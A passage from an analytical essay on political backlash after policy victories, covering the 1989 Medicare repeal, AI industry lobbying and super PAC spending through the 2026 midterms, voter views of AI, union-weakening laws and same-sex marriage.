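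Medicare enrollees paid for the new benefits themselves. Everyone paid a small flat premium, and those who owed more than a minimum amount of income tax also paid a surcharge of up to $800 a year. Pink Sheet's *Medicare Catastrophic Care Premiums May Be Reduced* reported that 60 percent would pay $4 a month in 1989, while a couple with an income of $74,000 would pay $1,600 a year. Moon calculates in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* that the poorest 70 percent of enrollees would have gained overall.

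The richer minority had good reason to object, because many already had similar coverage from a former employer and the law charged them for coverage they did not need. In August 1989 angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, one of the law's main supporters in the House. The people who would have gained from the law did not defend it as strongly.

The timing made this worse. The surcharge applied to income from 1989, but the limit on doctors' bills did not start until 1990 and the full drug benefit not until 1991. The hospital benefits also began in 1989, but they were the cheaper part of the package, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Medicare Tax Revolt of 1989* argued that the flat premium alone could pay for them. In July 1989 the Congressional Budget Office also raised its estimate of the cost of the drug benefit, which enrollees were already paying for but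 had not yet received.

The ACA's main benefits also came late, but so did its mandate penalty, which began in 2014, and opponents could not repeal the law in the meantime. If Mitt Romney, who had promised repeal, had beaten Obama in 2012, Congress might have voted on it before most beneficiaries had received anything. Because Obama won, the subsidies and the Medicaid expansion operated for three years before repeal had a realistic chance. The Medicare law, by contrast, lasted a little over 17 months before George H. W. Bush signed its repeal in December 1989.

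## The AI industry's response to regulation, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Affordable Care Act, the first laws on frontier AI gave few people a benefit they would notice losing. Most of these laws required the developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. These duties cost far less than a pause would, but AI investors and executives still built one of the largest single-issue groups in the 2026 midterm elections to fight such laws.

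### Rules and responses in order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required developers to report their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no known model had passed. Six weeks later Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in a post called *Politics and the Future* that the firm would start funding candidates according to their views on technology. Horowitz and his partner, Marc Andreessen, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, and the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

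The two investors also objected to Biden's policies on cryptocurrency and taxes, so the order was only one of their grievances. The order was easy to reverse and, like Bush's limit on stem cell funding, lasted only until a president who opposed it took office.

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Companies had lobbied to soften the draft, and they kept lobbying after it became law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay, and the European Commission proposed a shorter one that November, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products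 from August 2027 to August 2028.

In California, companies fought Senate Bill 1047 before it could become law. The bill, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

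New York followed a similar course. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and legislators agreed to reduce the fines and bring the text closer to California's before she signed it that December.

The companies' main federal goal was preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

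Trump took up the cause by executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an order of December 11, 2025, that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. None of these steps was a statute, but in May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

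| Measure | What happened to it | Main response | Timing of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Trump revoked it in 2025 | Investors funded sympathetic candidates | After a defeat |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | High-risk duties start later | Lobbying on the draft, then a campaign for delay | Before and after |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Newsom vetoed it | Lobbying against the bill | In advance |
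| SB 53, 2025 | Became law | Lobbying for federal rules instead | In advance |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Became law in a softer form | Lobbying, then a campaign against Bores | Before and after |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Senate removed it | New super PACs and executive action | After a defeat |

In the United States, the companies had the most success before a bill became law, with Colorado the main exception. Their lobbying preceded the veto of SB 1047 and the softening of the RAISE Act, although we cannot tell what either governor would have done without it. American business in the 1970s similarly blocked new proposals more easily than it repealed old laws.

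The companies had reason to care about state laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

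### Accelerationists, investors and firms

Accelerationists believe that AI development should go faster and that restricting it does more harm than good. In 2022 two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out the best-known version, effective accelerationism, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They described the growth of intelligence as a tendency of the physical universe, argued that people should help it along, and felt no special loyalty to biological life. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a computer hardware company.

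In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argues that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will cost lives. He calls deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder," and lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes. The manifesto appeared two weeks before Biden's order, so it was not a response to the order.

Investors and firms usually make narrower arguments. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and Horowitz say that heavy regulation protects large companies from start-ups. OpenAI has asked for one federal rulebook. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said in December 2026 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted consistent rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Unlike a committed accelerationist, a company that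 holds this view could accept a strict law as long as it applied everywhere.

The categories overlap, most obviously in Andreessen, whose firm has a large stake in OpenAI. His donations would look the same whether he gave from conviction or for profit. Firms also disagree about regulation, and Anthropic funds the campaign for stronger rules. Anthropic may be sincere, but it could also gain from rules that it already follows and its competitors do not.

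### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, about seven weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote. It favours light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. It was partly a response to the defeat in Congress and partly an attempt to prevent further defeats in the states, since California and New York had not yet finished their laws.

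The super PAC's money came from very few people. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the total connected to Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm at $100 million and reports that OpenAI's global policy chief helped conceive the group. OpenAI says it is independent of the group. Olson's theory would predict such a campaign, because each of these donors has enough at stake to pay for it alone.

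The network has a main committee and two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, lead the network.

Vlasto had been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that method as raising a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and rewarding possible allies in both parties. In 2024 crypto groups and companies supplied nearly half of all corporate money in the US elections, according to figures from the watchdog Public Citizen cited in Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025). Fairshake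 spent about $40 million that year against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat.

The advertisements often have little to do with the industry that pays for them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA," while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior." *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that an early television advertisement for Gober did not mention AI. The accelerationists' political consultants do not seem to have wanted to test accelerationist arguments on voters.

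Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, saw early on why Fairshake's method might not work for AI. Few Americans own cryptocurrency and most have no strong opinion about it, so a politician could drop the issue with little risk. But AI was already angering voters in both parties.

Meta soon started its own super PAC to oppose state regulation, and two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Public First had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not fund election campaigns.

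### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. He was not one of the favourites at the time. By the June 2026 vote the network had spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent more to help him, $15 million by its own count or about $13 million according to election filings.

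Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by roughly 39 percent to 35 with most votes counted. Leading the Future could claim that it had punished the author of a state AI law. But the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg all supported Lasher, and HR NEWS reports that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Any one of these advantages could explain the four-point margin. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally in the seat.

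Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous as the industry's enemy. His rise from outsider to second place is consistent with that, but the $13 million of advertising in his favour could also explain it.

The campaign hurt Leading the Future's relations with its own donors. Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, announced in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

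### Money and results in November 2026

After the Bores race, both networks largely avoided close contests. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future still had $34 million.

Published totals for the whole campaign range from under $60 million to over $180 million, mainly because they count different things:

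| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups on both sides | Over $180 million |
| All reported midterm spending by the two networks | At least $117 million |
| AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| The two networks' spending on congressional races up to October 26 | $59 million |

The largest figure comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on political money. It counts donations, including some the recipients had not spent. The $117 million adds Public First's own figure of $63 million to the $54 million or more that NDTV Profit reports for Leading the Future. That total includes money outside congressional races, such as over $2 million for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, and perhaps staff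 and general advertising. The $79 million, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, is higher than the $59 million partly because it covers other AI groups and the last week of the campaign.

Leading the Future's own figures leave about $50 million unexplained. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, spent at least $54 million and finished with just over $20 million. Some of the difference may have been pledges that never arrived, and some may have gone to the nonprofit arm, which discloses less.

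| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, no override of state laws |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (two races undecided at the time) | 10 |
| Best-known loss | Darline Graham, South Carolina | Alex Bores, New York |

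Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on Graham, a Republican senator from a state Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and a linked group, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost.

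Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's. But it also backed several Republicans who lost. Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress, so the Republicans backed by both networks were running in a bad year for their party.

### Whether the spending changed outcomes

Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because most of its candidates were likely to win anyway. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* notes that the network spent most of its money on likely winners and lost most of its riskier races.

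Primaries are a better test, since an unknown candidate has more to gain from advertising and there may be few other groups spending. Leading the Future put $27 million into them for this reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. White, in *Election results*, found that AI and crypto groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But many of those primaries were easy to predict. In Montana, Al Olszewski blamed his defeat in a Republican primary on $877,000 of advertisements for his opponent, but he lost by 30 points, which is probably too wide a margin for the advertisements to explain.

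The best case that spending changed a result may come from the other side. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who helps lead her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her March primary after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to support her. The race was close enough that this spending could have decided it.

Donors may care more about how the winners vote than about who wins, and here too the return on their spending looks uncertain. Donalds endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future ran ads for him. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," called for federal "guardrails" after his election.

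Members of Congress kept proposing ambitious AI bills after Bores lost in June 2026, so the industry's spending did not scare them away from the subject. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety assessments and independent audits for the largest models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI. The spending may still have led some members, including ones it never targeted, to keep quiet or ask for weaker terms, and election results would not show that.

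Blocking bills requires less money than electing a friendly majority. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election. Democrats will have 56 seats. The 60-vote threshold also makes it hard to pass federal preemption of state AI laws. By December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a general AI safety law nor a ban on state ones.

### What voters thought about AI

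In the main exit poll, 23 percent of voters said "AI and data centers" had been "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called the issue a "major factor," according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), which cites NBC. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 76 percent would oppose a new data center in their community.

CBS and NBC published similar results, but these are not independent because, according to AP, one firm, SSRS, conducted a shared survey for AP and six television networks. Although 56 percent called AI and data centers crucial or major, about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick one issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Trump's approval rating was 38 percent and most voters thought the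 war with Iran was a mistake, so Democrats would probably have done well even if nobody had mentioned AI.

The question's wording also combines two subjects, so someone who fears superintelligence and someone who fears a higher electricity bill could give the same answer. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed having a data center nearby. When asked to explain their views on data centers in their own words, 28 percent of all respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but this does not show that the issue changed their votes.

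Voters could act on data centers directly through local ballot measures. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures in ten states, all but one of which went against the industry. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes. Other trackers' counts differ slightly because they include different measures and some results came late.

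Polls about AI itself are negative but less lopsided:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Should government keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Opinion of AI | 43% favourable, 54% unfavourable |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% good, 57% bad |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI help or harm society more? | About two-thirds harm |

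In the ABC poll, 65 percent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Half said AI was good for them personally. A campaign for or against a pause would therefore start with a public that distrusts AI but is more worried about jobs than about the dangers a pause is mainly meant to prevent.

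### Whether supporters of regulation relaxed

Supporters of regulation had won three notable victories by the end of 2025: the Senate vote against preemption, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They then increased their efforts. Public First, which had just formed when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, later spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Another group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 and spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, both of whom lost.

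This is evidence against winner demobilization, but the supporters had little chance to relax. Trump's order against state laws came in the same month as the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future was already attacking Bores. As in the abortion conflict after *Roe*, an active opponent gave the winners a reason to keep raising money. Public First also depends heavily on Anthropic, so its budget partly reflects one company's strategy. There are no comparable figures for the members or small donors of AI safety campaign groups.

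Supporters of regulation also defended it unevenly. They could not save Biden's executive order, and in Colorado they lost requirements that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, considered important for safety and testing. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports in early 2026, but he intends to reintroduce it.

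In the month after the election, supporters of regulation became more ambitious. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, began to rewrite it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had offered companies a three-year override of state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia objected. Trahan's new outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1.

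The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Neither bill has passed. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates Leading the Future backs.

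## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The winning side had a documented fall in membership after only one of the eight victories below, while the losing side increased its effort after at least six. The two restrictions on biological research have separate rows because they ended differently. "No figures" means there are no membership, income or spending records to compare.

| Victory | Winners | Losers | Did the winners' effort fall? | Did the losers' effort rise? | What was reversed | Time taken |
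|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe v. Wade*, 1973 | Abortion rights groups | Abortion opponents | Perhaps in the 1980s; no yearly figures | Yes, but it was already rising; amount unknown | Public funding, then the ruling | 3 years; 49 years |
| *Dobbs*, 2022 | Abortion opponents | Abortion rights groups | No visible fall in activity; no figures for income | Yes, though many donations faded within a year | Restrictions in a few states; the ruling stands | 5 months to 2 years |
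| Prohibition, 1919 | Dry groups | Brewers, distillers, drinkers | Yes, in membership; no figures for the League's income | Brewers mostly gave up, and new groups formed | The whole national ban | Almost 15 years |
| Consumer and environmental laws, 1966–76 | Consumer and environmental groups | Companies | No figures for the 1970s | Yes; no figures from before 1966 | Very little; business mainly blocked new laws | – |
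| Stem cell funding limit, 2001 | Opponents of embryo research | Patients and scientists | No figures | Yes | The limit, but not the older ban on funding embryo destruction | 7½ years |
| Virus research pause, 2014 | Critics of the experiments | Virologists | No figures; leading critics stayed active | No figures; no public campaign | The pause, once officials had adopted review rules | 3 years |
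| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Supporters of wider insurance | Republicans, conservative groups | Weak defence until 2017; no figures | Yes, starting before the law passed | Medicaid expansion in some states; the mandate penalty | 2 years; 7 years |
| AI rules, 2023–25 | Supporters of regulation | AI investors, some companies | No, it rose | Yes | Biden's order; parts of the EU and Colorado laws | 1 to 2 years |

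The evidence for loser countermobilization is much stronger than the evidence for winner demobilization, partly because the losers are better documented. The Anti-Saloon League refused to file accounts while its opponents filed theirs, and writers on the 1970s have counted corporate lobbyists more carefully than members of consumer groups. Better records might show that more winners demobilized, but also that more of the losers' growth began before the defeat, as it did among opponents of abortion and of the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

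### Conditions for strong opposition

Concentrated financial loss predicts strong opposition less reliably than Olson's theory suggests. The theory fits the companies of the 1970s and the AI investors, who had enough at stake to pay for a campaign. But the brewers lost more from Prohibition than anyone else and mostly gave up, and the virologists whose projects stalled in 2014 never ran a public campaign. Most abortion opponents lost no money because of *Roe*, yet they built one of the most durable movements in American politics.

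Whether opponents have an existing organization to use or copy is a better guide, especially to how quickly they mobilize. *Roe*'s opponents had the Catholic Church's network, *Dobbs*'s opponents had the abortion funds, and AI investors could copy a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had already tested. By contrast, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment began with one man's lunch group and took about ten years to become effective.

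*Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* (Hertel-Fernandez 2018) describes how three conservative networks divided up the fight against the ACA's Medicaid expansion. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators together with companies and activists, drafted bills to refuse the federal money. Think tanks in the State Policy Network supplied research and commentary, and Americans for Prosperity ran advertisements threatening legislators who supported expansion. States were more likely to refuse expansion where these networks were stronger and worked together more closely.

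Most of the strong opposition campaigns had wealthy allies, some of whom, such as Pierre du Pont, had originally approved of the policy they later fought. Political parties tended to join late. Republicans in Congress did not vote against abortion more often than Democrats until six years after *Roe*, and the Democrats did not endorse repeal until 13 years after Prohibition was ratified. The ACA is the main exception, because Republicans opposed it from the start. The virologists of 2014 had neither a wealthy patron nor a party behind them, and their opposition was the weakest of the eight.

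### Conditions for reversal

Several reversals came after new people took office, and how much they could do depended on the form of the victory. A president could end the stem cell limit or Biden's AI order with a signature. Overturning *Roe* took three new justices, and repealing Prohibition took two-thirds of Congress and 36 states.

Losers without national power did better when they had another venue. Opponents of *Dobbs* could still win state ballot measures, and the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on Medicaid let opponents of the ACA fight the law's Medicaid expansion in state legislatures.

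Policies were also easier to reverse when few people would notice losing them, or when those who would notice had little influence. Congress removed the ACA's mandate penalty but kept its protections for people who were already ill. The Hyde Amendment mostly affected poor women. The Medicare law of 1988 was meant to benefit millions of people, but Congress repealed it before most of the benefits started.

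A policy with a built-in end date could lapse even when many people benefited from it. The ACA's extra subsidies expired while about 20 million people were receiving them, because opponents only had to block a new law. The virus research pause also had an end condition, and it ended without much visible pressure from the researchers it affected.

Almost all the evidence that weak enforcement leads to reversal comes from Prohibition, when corruption and crowded courts gave repeal campaigners some of their best arguments. But evasion can also make repeal seem less urgent. Abortion pills sent by post now let many women get around state bans, and most of those bans remain in force.

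### Disputes that produced no backlash

All of these cases are well known partly because opponents fought back. A list that starts with *Roe* and Prohibition will therefore overstate how often policy victories provoke strong opposition and how often they are later overturned.

Patashnik tries to correct for this in *Countermobilization* with a chapter called "Where's the Backlash?" It covers disputes over the air traffic controllers, the savings and loan crisis, and welfare benefits for people with felony drug convictions. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, he argues that policies provoke backlash by imposing losses, going too far or challenging arrangements people are strongly attached to. All three policies imposed losses on somebody, so losses alone are not enough to provoke it.

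The controllers are the most surprising example because they had a strong grievance and a union. In 1981 they asked for a 32-hour week and a large pay rise, and most of them walked out on August 3 (The Intercept, 2021). The strike was illegal because they worked for the government. Reagan fired the strikers who did not return, and their union lost the right to represent controllers. The public sided with Reagan (Piccorossi, 2011). In Patashnik's terms, the strikers had a motive to fight back but had lost most of their means.

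The rescue of failed savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, spread a very large cost over all taxpayers. Once the government had spent the money, there was little left to repeal. A 1996 law barred people with felony drug convictions from food stamps and cash aid unless their state decided otherwise, and many states later restored the benefits. SoRelle lists this restoration among the changes that met no backlash, although voters often consider such beneficiaries undeserving. Taxpayers who disliked restoring the benefits lost very little by it, and perhaps few heard about it.

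Other victories survive organized opposition. In 2024 Massachusetts tightened its gun laws by requiring serial numbers on homemade "ghost guns" and widening its definition of assault-style firearms. Gun rights groups are among the best organized in the country, and opponents could challenge the law in a statewide vote. Voters kept it in November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures, from abortion to LGBTQ rights* (2026).

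### Policies that weaken their opponents

The controllers' defeat and the brewers' collapse suggest that a victory might prevent countermobilization by damaging the losers' organizations. Hertel-Fernandez tested this idea on American public sector unions, where some of the damage was intentional.

In the 1960s and 1970s many states gave their employees the right to bargain collectively, and the unions grew into a powerful lobby. Conservative politicians founded ALEC in 1973 partly because teachers' unions kept beating them in state legislatures. ALEC later wrote model bills to make it harder for public unions to collect dues or bargain over pay. Leaders in these conservative networks openly said they wanted to reduce the unions' political power.

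Hertel-Fernandez found eight states that passed such bills with support from at least one of the two other networks: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Wisconsin. He then compared union membership across all states from 1996 to 2016. In simplified form, his model was

*share of public employees in unions = effect of the bill + state effect + year effect + controls.*

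The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as political culture, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The controls include unemployment and which party ran the state.

| Measure | Change after a bill passed | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Public employees in unions | −5 percentage points | About 15% |
| Income of the largest teachers' union, per worker in the state | −$1.51 | About 17% |
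| Political acts per government employee, out of five | −0.31 | Nearly a third |
| Government employees contacted by non-party groups | −12 percentage points | – |

The five political acts included donating to a campaign and attending a rally. Government employees remained as interested in politics as before, so their participation most likely declined because weaker unions asked fewer of them to take part. Private sector employees showed no consistent change.

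The data are observational, as Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges, so something else could have caused both the bills and the decline. But union membership was stable in the years before the bills passed, which counts against the idea that states only attacked unions that were already failing. The bills also varied widely. Wisconsin's sharply limited bargaining, while Colorado's only made unions publish their agreements, so the average effect probably hides large differences between states.

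*From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) uses a stronger design, comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. It finds that "right-to-work" laws, which stop unions from requiring fees from every worker they represent, cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points.

Attempts to weaken opponents can also have less effect than expected. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that government employees could not be forced to pay fees to a union they had not joined. Many observers expected public unions to shrink sharply, but DiSalvo (2022) shows in *By the Numbers* that the share of public employees in unions stayed largely flat. The ruling left collective bargaining in place, which may have given members enough reason to stay.

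### Same-sex marriage, 2003 to 2026

Same-sex marriage provoked a strong countermobilization and survived it. On November 18, 2003, a ruling by the state's highest court made Massachusetts the first state to legalize same-sex marriage. Only three states had banned it in their constitutions before then. Another 26 did so in the next five years, according to *States With Voter-Approved Constitutional Bans on Same-Sex Marriage, 1998-2008* (Liu, 2008).

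This opposition predated the Massachusetts ruling. *Elite Mobilization* (2019), a study of campaigns against gay rights, describes a national campaign by conservative organizations that led 41 states to consider laws against same-sex marriage in 1996 alone. In June 2003, five months before the ruling, leaders of the Christian right formed what became the Arlington Group. They planned a federal amendment and ballot measures in 13 states. The group grew to 70 organizations and worked closely with George W. Bush's re-election campaign.

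State constitutional bans on same-sex marriage were protected from state judges and ordinary legislative votes, but not from federal courts. According to WBHM's *‘Equal dignity’*, same-sex marriage was legal in 37 states by early 2015, but only 16 had chosen it, and federal courts had struck down the bans in the rest. That June, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court extended the right to the whole country. Most of the opponents' state victories had lasted about a decade or less, even though opponents had run large campaigns and won the most durable form of ban a state could offer.

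Public opinion was changing at the same time. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Voters in Maryland, Maine and Washington approved it directly in 2012, though with no more than 54 percent of the vote in any state, as The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, points out.

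FOX 13's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* reports that *Obergefell* has stood for 11 years and that the Supreme Court has rejected a request to overturn it. Terry Schilling, who leads the conservative American Principles Project, told The Daily Signal that the case was "a textbook example of what happens when an issue falls out of politics." *Obergefell* may be better protected than *Roe* was, because married couples would notice losing their right, while *Roe* protected patients who had needed an abortion once, years earlier. But *Roe* was also intact after 11 years, so *Obergefell*'s survival so far is weak evidence that it will last.

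Some supporters of same-sex marriage have prepared for a reversal of *Obergefell*. *Marriage Bans*, a tracker by the Movement Advancement Project, which supports gay rights, lists 32 states with unenforceable bans that could take effect again if the ruling were overturned. Virginia voters removed their state's ban from its constitution in November 2026 by 56 percent to 43 (Sugg, 2026, *Virginia votes to officially remove same-sex marriage ban from state constitution*). This is the opposite of demobilization, and the overturning of *Roe* seems to have prompted it.

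Opponents also moved to new issues. *Elite Mobilization* cites the political scientist Vesla Weaver's idea of "frontlash," in which the losers of one dispute start another they are more likely to win. In 2026 Washington and Colorado, which allowed same-sex marriage before *Obergefell*, approved limits on transgender students in school sports. Someone counting only campaigns against same-sex marriage would conclude that the losing side had given up, even if the same organizations were as busy as before.

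### Whether gay rights victories turned the public against them

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested a warning commentators often make, that a court that moves too fast will turn the public against the group it is trying to help. They recruited 2,402 people online and gave each a randomly chosen news story. One story reported that a state court had legalized same-sex marriage, another that a legislature had done so, and a third described a gay pride parade. A control group read about gun policy. If gay rights victories cause a backlash in opinion, people who read about them should have become more hostile to same-sex marriage or to gay people than the control group.

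They did not, even among evangelical Christians and people who favour social hierarchy. Because an invented story might be too weak to provoke anyone, the researchers also compared attitudes before and after June 26, 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled for same-sex couples in two widely reported cases. Opinions of same-sex marriage, the intensity of those opinions and warmth towards gay people stayed about the same.

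The results are strong evidence against a sudden turn in opinion, but some earlier research found evidence of one. In polls, support for legal gay relationships fell after the Supreme Court struck down sodomy laws in 2003 and after the Massachusetts ruling later that year. It then rose for most of the next two decades.

*Elite Mobilization*, by the same researchers, uses Iowa to explain how opponents won so many elections if the public was not turning against gay rights. Iowa voters removed three of the state's Supreme Court justices in 2010, after the court had legalized same-sex marriage. No Iowa justice had lost such a vote in the 48 years the state had held them. A losing candidate for governor launched the campaign against the justices 16 months after the ruling, though reporters called the result a popular backlash. Six contributions supplied $990,851, and only about 18 percent of the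 money came from inside Iowa, compared with almost 62 percent from within the state in similar contests elsewhere.

Large donations from other states funded the campaign, but they don't explain why Iowans voted as they did. Only about 27 percent of the public agreed with the ruling, so the campaign could win without changing anyone's mind if it got existing opponents to turn over the ballot and vote in a contest that many people skip. More than 100 pastors preached against the judges on the three Sundays before the election.

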